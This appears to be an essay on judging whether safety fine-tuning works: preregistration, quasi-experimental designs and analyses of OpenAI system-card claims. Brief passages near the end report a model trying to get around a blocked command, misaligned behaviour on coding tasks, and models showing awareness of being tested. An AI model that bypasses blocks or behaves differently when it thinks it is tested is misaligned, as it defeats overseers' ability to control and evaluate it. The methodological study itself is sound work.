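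Naboulsi registered the prediction that training would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting. The prediction failed in a study with 73% power to detect the effect, and failed again when adding three registered models raised the power to 83%. Asking for citations increased fabrication more than asking for a longer answer did, by 12.6 points with the registered procedure and 28.4 with a corrected one. Naboulsi reports both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.

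The most striking result was that asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in fine-tuned models than in pre-trained ones (*p* = 2 × 10⁻³⁴). A *p*-value that small must be due mainly to the number of answers. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the twelve models belong to only three families.

How much trust an amendment deserves depends on what the researcher had already seen. The Nepali study's first amendment fixed four bugs and set the primary analysis before any training run had produced a result, so it deserves nearly as much trust as the original plan. A later amendment, written after all the main results were in, registered an additional set of runs before they were carried out. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) describes experiments registered at that stage as "preregistered follow-up tests, not independent confirmations". The interpretation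 can also change. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), which trained four versions of a model with each of eight seeds, kept its registered comparison but disclosed that it had reinterpreted the comparison after seeing the result.

Dates need to be precise because AI experiments are quick. The plan for *norregel* (2026), a test of whether models know figures in Norwegian law, was published at 16:18, and the main runs began 27 minutes later. The author had a list of models but did not publish it until the next day, although the plan required publishing it before any results. The paper reports this delay as one of 13 deviations. Gringras likewise discloses using pilot data in the main analysis of IatroBench after registering a promise not to.

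### Objections

Preregistration still lets researchers explore, which they often say they need to do, but it requires them to label the results as exploratory. Exploring can reveal effects that nobody could have registered in advance, such as a model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaving when a user mentions a fishing trip. A developer who finds such an effect can then register it as a hypothesis and test it on new prompts, which may take only a day for a language model.

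*Reproducibility* (2025) acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers generally recommend it. AI conferences and journals did not require it at the time. Much of the delay depends on the kind of preregistration, since getting a public time stamp for a plan takes only minutes. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that some people use the word for a plan that only gets a time stamp, and others for one that other scientists review first.

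The benefit of preregistration is harder to measure. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies in the social sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration prevents false findings, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways or test riskier ideas.

A company that can carry out a large training run only once can still register the test questions, outcomes, judge and analysis in advance, which removes most of the opportunities to make choices after seeing the results. It can't estimate the variation between runs from one run, so unless it has other evidence, its claim has to be about that model and not the training recipe.

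Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve or prompts leak into training data. But the plan can fix the procedure for drawing prompts instead of the prompts, or commit to a secret set by publishing its hash. A third party can also hold the prompts. In July 2026, NIST began testing models on data that their developers can't see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If a third party writes the prompts after the registration, it is also harder to run the experiment first and register it afterward.

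### A model plan for a study of fabrication

*PREP-Eval v1.0* gives a general step-by-step protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. The plan below is for a developer who wants to know whether the safety examples in a fine-tuning mix reduce false answers and can do 24 training runs of a small model. Before registering the plan, the developer should run a few pilot fine-tunes on separate questions to check its assumption about how much results vary between runs.

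| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average difference in false answers between models trained with and without the safety examples, over repeated training runs and all short factual questions of this type, without web search |
| Arms | 12 treated runs; 12 placebo runs with ordinary examples in place of the safety examples; the starting model, with and without a safety prompt, for description only |
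| Primary outcome | Wrong answers per question |
| Smallest effect that matters | A fall of 4 points from an expected 12% |
| Guard measures | Right answers per question and score on ordinary tasks; the largest acceptable loss on each is 3 points |
| Secondary outcomes | Share of made-up items treated as real; unsupported claims in long answers; Holm's correction for both |
| Questions | 2,000 new questions about unrelated facts, from writers who have seen no model's answers; the same questions for every run |
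| Harness and judge | Identical settings; one answer per question from each run; fixed judge version and instructions; blind human checks of 1,000 random answers per arm to adjust the judge's rates |
| Power | Close to 80% if runs vary by 3 points, the arms disagree on 8% of questions and the judge errs on 1% of answers; a separate calculation for each guard |
| Exclusions | None; one retry after a technical error in any arm; missing replies count as wrong, and as abstentions in a second analysis |
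| Checkpoint rule | The last checkpoint of every run; the next seed on a fixed list replaces a run that crashes |
| Analysis | Treated minus placebo, with a 95% interval from a mixed model that includes runs and questions; no analysis until all 24 runs are complete |
| Rules for claims | Interval wholly below zero: the safety examples reduced false answers. Wholly above −4: any reduction is too small to matter. Neither: unresolved. No claim of overall improvement unless both guards pass |
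| Exploratory | Results by subject, scores from other judges, and anything else not listed here |
| Amendments | Public and dated, with the reason and a list of the results already seen; report the outcome under both the old and the new rule |

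## What can be concluded when the training cannot be repeated?

A developer that can afford only one large training run can't train a placebo model of the same size, and an outsider usually can't train either model. Both have to use existing data to estimate what would have happened without the safety training. Social scientists handle such problems with *quasi-experiments*, which are studies of a treatment that nobody assigned at random. In *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, Chowdhury recommends them for AI products because companies already introduce features in some places before others. Each quasi-experimental design relies on an assumption about what would have happened without the treatment.

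| Design | What it compares | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated comparison group | Treated cases with cases that did not get the training | Without the training, both groups would have had the same failure rate |
| Interrupted time series | Results after the training with the trend before it | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time |
| Difference-in-differences | The change in treated cases with the change in untreated cases | Without the training, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
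| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above a cutoff for treatment with cases just below it | Without the training, failure rates would not jump at the cutoff |

### Comparing different model families

Suppose five models from 2024 fail on 20% of harmful requests and five from 2026 fail on 8%. Only the newer ones had a certain kind of safety training, but they probably also had better pre-training data and longer fine-tuning of every sort. Release date is a *confounder*, something related to both the treatment and the outcome that can make a useless treatment look effective. Statistical adjustment can't remove the confounding here, because no two models from the same year differ in whether they had the safety training.

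König and colleagues describe the same problem in capability research. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Their designs may be the reason, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resemble the benchmarks. Published scores are also biased because some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice before the test, which removes some of the confounding. König and colleagues caution that this also changes what is measured, from how good the original training was to how well each model adapts to the test. A study that pools many model families estimates an average effect, which may be wrong for any one family.

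### A series of releases

An interrupted time series needs many measurements before the treatment, so that the researcher can separate its effect from an existing trend and from ordinary ups and downs. Published results for language models rarely go back far enough. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant is better than most, because OpenAI gives the share of acceptable answers for four successive Instant models. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads.)

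| Test | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 56.1% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% |

The jump in resistance to prompt injection lasted through two more releases, so it was not a fluke. The gore score had already fallen by 8 points and risen by 10 before its last drop of 16, which makes that drop less remarkable than a before-and-after comparison would suggest. The decline on sexual content had begun one release earlier. Three earlier points are too few to establish a trend, and every release changed many things at once. We can therefore tell from the series when a score changed, but not whether safety training caused the change.

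### A cutoff

Language models read text in pieces called subwords, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the vocabulary by adding subwords in order of usefulness until it reaches an arbitrary size, such as 32,000. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this stopping point as the cutoff in a regression discontinuity. Subwords just inside and just outside the vocabulary should be very similar, so a sharp difference in how well the model predicts their characters must come from inclusion. Inclusion made the characters about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million weights, and up to 17 times as probable in small models.

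A developer could create a similar cutoff by writing safety examples for every topic on which the starting model fails more than 10% of the time. If the trained model fails 6% of the time on topics just above the cutoff and 8.5% on topics just below it, the estimated effect is −2.5 percentage points. Regression to the mean adds little bias here, because topics on both sides started with nearly the same failure rate and should regress about equally.

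However, thousands of subwords lie near the edge of a vocabulary, while a safety dataset may cover only a few dozen topics. The estimate also applies only to topics near the 10% line, but the developer probably cares most about the worst topics.

### A worked difference-in-differences

Suppose that a developer's safety examples cover some topics and not others. After training, failures fall from 20% to 11% on the targeted topics and from 15% to 12% on the untargeted ones. The estimated effect is

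(11 − 20) − (12 − 15) = −9 + 3 = −6 points

The targeted topics started with a failure rate 5 points higher, which doesn't by itself bias the estimate. Anything that lowered both failure rates equally, such as a more lenient judge, cancels out. The estimate requires *parallel trends*, meaning that the failure rate on the targeted topics would also have fallen by 3 points without the safety examples.

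That may be false if the developer targeted these topics because they did badly on one noisy test, since regression to the mean would lower their failure rate more than that of the other topics. Earlier releases offer a partial check. If failures had gone from 24% to 20% on the targeted topics and from 16% to 15% on the others in the previous round, the gap was already closing by 3 points per release, which leaves only half of the 6-point estimate to attribute to the fine-tuning.

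The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Failures on the untargeted topics fell by 3 points, which is a fifth of their starting rate. If failures on the targeted topics would also have fallen by a fifth without the fine-tuning, their rate would have reached 16%, and the estimate shrinks to −5 points. Chowdhury notes that researchers can often verify parallel trends only in part, and recommends using several comparison groups.

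A developer with a single run can do better by choosing at random which topics get safety examples, because this makes the trends parallel on average. König and colleagues describe a similar method in privacy research, where researchers randomly choose which marker texts go into the training data.

### All topics share the same weights

Every design in the table above also assumes *no interference*, which means that treating one case doesn't affect the others. A new arithmetic program in one school has little effect on a school across town. But a model uses the same weights for every topic, so training it to be careful about poisons may change how it talks about drugs or cooking.

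Let *d* be the change that would have happened on every topic anyway, *τ* the effect of the safety examples on targeted topics and *s* their spillover onto the others. The targeted topics change by *d* + *τ* and the untargeted ones by *d* + *s*, so

difference-in-differences = (*d* + *τ*) − (*d* + *s*) = *τ* − *s*

Each row below produces exactly the failure rates in the example.

| Change that would have happened anyway (*d*) | Spillover (*s*) | True effect on targeted topics (*τ*) | Estimate |
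|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −9 | −6 |
| −5 | +2 | −4 | −6 |

In the second row, the model has learned a general caution, and the estimate understates the benefit by a third. In the third, the safety examples made other topics worse, as some defenses did in the experiments by Meng and colleagues, and the estimate is too favorable. The four failure rates are not enough to determine which row is correct. A developer who is confident that neither *d* nor *s* is above zero can conclude that the effect lies between −6 and −9 points. Comparison topics that are remote from the targeted ones should reduce spillover, but they are less likely to follow the same trend.

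König and colleagues call the no-interference assumption "strained" in any study whose treated and untreated cases come from the same training run. They consider interference a central threat to internal validity, say researchers have hardly discussed it, and offer no statistical correction. Their examples include the vocabulary study and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), which used difference-in-differences to measure how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text.

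For each batch of training texts, Lesci and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed from just before it trained on the batch to some later point. They then subtracted the change on texts the model never trained on. Besides parallel trends, the method assumes *no anticipation*, meaning that a batch has no effect before the model reaches it. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, larger models memorized more and forgot more slowly. Their results could be predicted from those of the smaller models.

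Interference probably does less harm in that study than it would in a safety study. Training on a batch teaches the model some general English, which helps it with the untrained texts, and the subtraction removes this shared gain. That suits a study of memorization, but in safety training, a gain that extends to other topics is part of what the developer hoped for.

### Small models as stand-ins

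A developer who can afford one large run can usually afford many small ones, and can compare treated models with placebos at that size. König and colleagues point out that this can measure the effect in small models very well. However, no number of small runs can settle whether the effect is the same in the large model.

Attempts to predict the results of pre-training a large model from smaller ones have had mixed success. One group accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions often fail when the training data change, and small models can't reveal a behavior that appears only above a certain size, as evaluation awareness could. Placebo results also differed between a small model and a larger one in the experiments by Meng and colleagues.

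Experiments on smaller models of several sizes help to estimate the effect of the safety examples. If the examples lower failures by 6, 5 and 5 points in models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, it is reasonable to expect a similar effect in a somewhat larger model. That expectation is not reasonable if the effect shrinks as the models grow, for example from 6 points to 3 and then 1.

A developer can also keep the large model and use a treatment that needs less compute, such as adding a little safety data at the end of training instead of throughout. König and colleagues warn that this may measure a different effect. For example, privacy researchers often estimate what a model would leak after seeing texts once in pre-training by fine-tuning it on those texts several times, which overestimates the leakage.

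### Old and new models side by side

Comparing users who get different models avoids interference through shared weights. In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a model to some users first, and the users still waiting are the untreated group. Chowdhury gives the example of a social network that introduces an AI moderator in a few regions and compares the change in complaints there with the change elsewhere. If the company picked those regions for business reasons, the researcher still has to defend the assumption of parallel trends. Assigning users at random to the old or the new model makes that assumption unnecessary.

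Detecting a change in rare failures takes a lot of traffic. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and the old model handles a tenth of those badly, an experiment needs about 4.7 million messages per group for an 80% chance of detecting that the new model halves the failure rate. It needs more if the messages come in clusters from the same users. Large companies have that much traffic but seldom publish the results. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the score on simulated conversations about emotional reliance fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, a drop that was not statistically significant. OpenAI reports that it saw no increase in bad responses during "online experimentation", but it gives no rates or intervals, so readers can't tell how large an increase it could have missed.

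Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only the effect of the whole release. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, the company would have to give some users a placebo model, which few companies would want to do if they expect that model to be less safe.

Outside researchers have less control. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance. A company may update the model or its safety filters during such a study, and people in the control group may use AI anyway. The proposed remedies include providing fixed, versioned copies of models and using phased rollouts as natural experiments.

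Outsiders can also test an unchanged reference model every time they test a new one. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs, but in 7.3% on a revised version of the test later the same month. A new model that scored 5% on the revised test would have looked no better than Sol to anyone using the old figure. OpenAI avoided this problem by running the models again on the revised test. For an outsider, the best reference is a model with downloadable weights, because its owner can't change the outsider's copy. The reference corrects for a changed harness only if the change affects both models equally, and in the GPT-4 dispute, LeetCode's checker affected the models very unequally.

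### OpenAI's claim about sensitive conversations

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% in conversations involving psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence for this claim.

| Evidence | Compared with | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm | Emotional reliance |
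|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in unsatisfactory responses in real use | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, as rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses on an automated test | Previous GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings are the most independent evidence, but they compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, so the difference includes the effects of everything OpenAI changed between the two.

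The figures from real use have the right baseline, but other parts of the product were changing too. OpenAI had added access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced this routing in early September. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from late September in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described tests of routing individual messages. The model update followed on October 3. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to both the improved model and additional safeguards.

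Routing can also change which conversations remain in the sample, and so can detection errors, which OpenAI acknowledges are hard to avoid when only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose half of the conversations that a detector flags are real cases, and the model handles 20% of the real cases badly and none of the false alarms. The measured failure rate is 10%. If only a quarter of the flagged conversations are real cases the next month, the measured rate falls to 5% even though the model has not changed.

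OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a better analysis because it gives scores for the August and October models on nine categories outside the update's stated aims, such as hate and extremism. The last column subtracts the average change across those nine categories.

| Category | Failures, August | Failures, October | Change (points) | Difference-in-differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
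| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 72.7% | 7.4% | −65.3 | −60.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −46.9 | −41.9 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −8.5 | −3.5 |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −5.9 | −0.9 |
| Average of nine other categories | 19.6% | 14.6% | −5.0 | |

In absolute terms, the October model improved only slightly more on self-harm than on unrelated subjects. Proportionally, the contrast is clearer, since self-harm failures fell by about 45% and failures on unrelated subjects by 26%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so the small differences could be due to chance. They could also be smaller than the training's real effect, if the training improved the unrelated subjects too.

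The two very large differences come from new tests. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, then ran the August model on them. This favors the October model. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the October model and to track its performance, so the August model may have failed partly because OpenAI had not trained it on those guides. These biases probably don't explain a fall from 73% to 7%, because the October model was an update of the August one and should have shared many of its weaknesses.

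The evidence firmly supports the weakest claim, that the updated model had a lower measured failure rate. Together with the clinicians' ratings, it also makes a real change in behavior likely, though the true reduction may differ from the measured 65% to 80%. The safety content plausibly caused the change, because the gains were so concentrated in two of the areas OpenAI was working on, but there was no comparison update without that content. The update evidently didn't improve everything, since the rate of fabricated answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%.

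### A claim of fewer factual errors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. OpenAI measured whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The card shows both results in a chart but gives no figures in the text.

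The second measure is especially prone to selection bias. Each reported error is one that an earlier model made, so a new model with equally many but different errors would repeat the reported errors less often. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* makes a similar point about an earlier card. OpenAI again doesn't report which models the complaints were about, so the size of Astra's advantage is unknown.

The share of responses that contain an error depends on how many claims the model makes. In the GPT-5.5 results that thezvi quotes, individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but responses with an error were only 3% less common, because the new model made more claims. Conversely, a model that makes fewer claims per response can produce fewer responses with errors even if its individual claims are no more accurate.

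Shorter replies could help explain why GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the card later, also makes "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor. Its replies were about 45% shorter on HealthBench, the test of medical answers. Astra's replies on that test were about as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so length is a less likely explanation for Astra's improvement, at least if its replies to the flagged conversations were similar in length.

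Nearly everything changed between the two models. OpenAI describes alignment work on Astra that ranged from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and Astra is also more capable. The comparison shows a lower measured error rate on this set of conversations, which probably reflects a real reduction of unknown size. With so many changes, it can't show whether safety fine-tuning contributed to that reduction, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it did.

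The same card has a stronger comparison for a different outcome. OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol redo 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks and counted serious signs of misaligned behavior. There were 42, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, a fall of 36% with a rough 95% interval from 6% to 57%. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the fall was about the same when OpenAI left out tasks where any of the three models it compared had shown such awareness. Because the tasks were identical and the counts are public, readers can judge the role of chance. The comparison is still between two whole models, so it does not isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning.

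### What developers could disclose

The analysis of the October update was possible only because OpenAI published results for topics it had not targeted. Developers should routinely publish such results, along with the number of prompts and the scores of several earlier releases on the same version of the test, so that outsiders can check for parallel trends. They should also name the topics they targeted, explain how they chose them, and say which model's failures the test prompts came from.

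To judge claims about real use, readers need the date of every change to routing, system prompts and filters, along with the detector's error rates before and after. A developer can also report results with each safeguard switched on and off. OpenAI has since compared responses with and without "safety summaries", one of ChatGPT's safeguards outside the weights, so this is feasible. Reports on factual accuracy should give the number of claims per response alongside the error rate.

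The most useful disclosure would be to keep the starting model available for at least several months after it is replaced, under a fixed version name and without the consumer product's filters. Outsiders could then run both models on prompts the developer has never seen. They still couldn't separate the effect of the safety examples from that of the rest of the training, but the developer could help by publishing its small-scale placebo comparisons, including any that showed no benefit.
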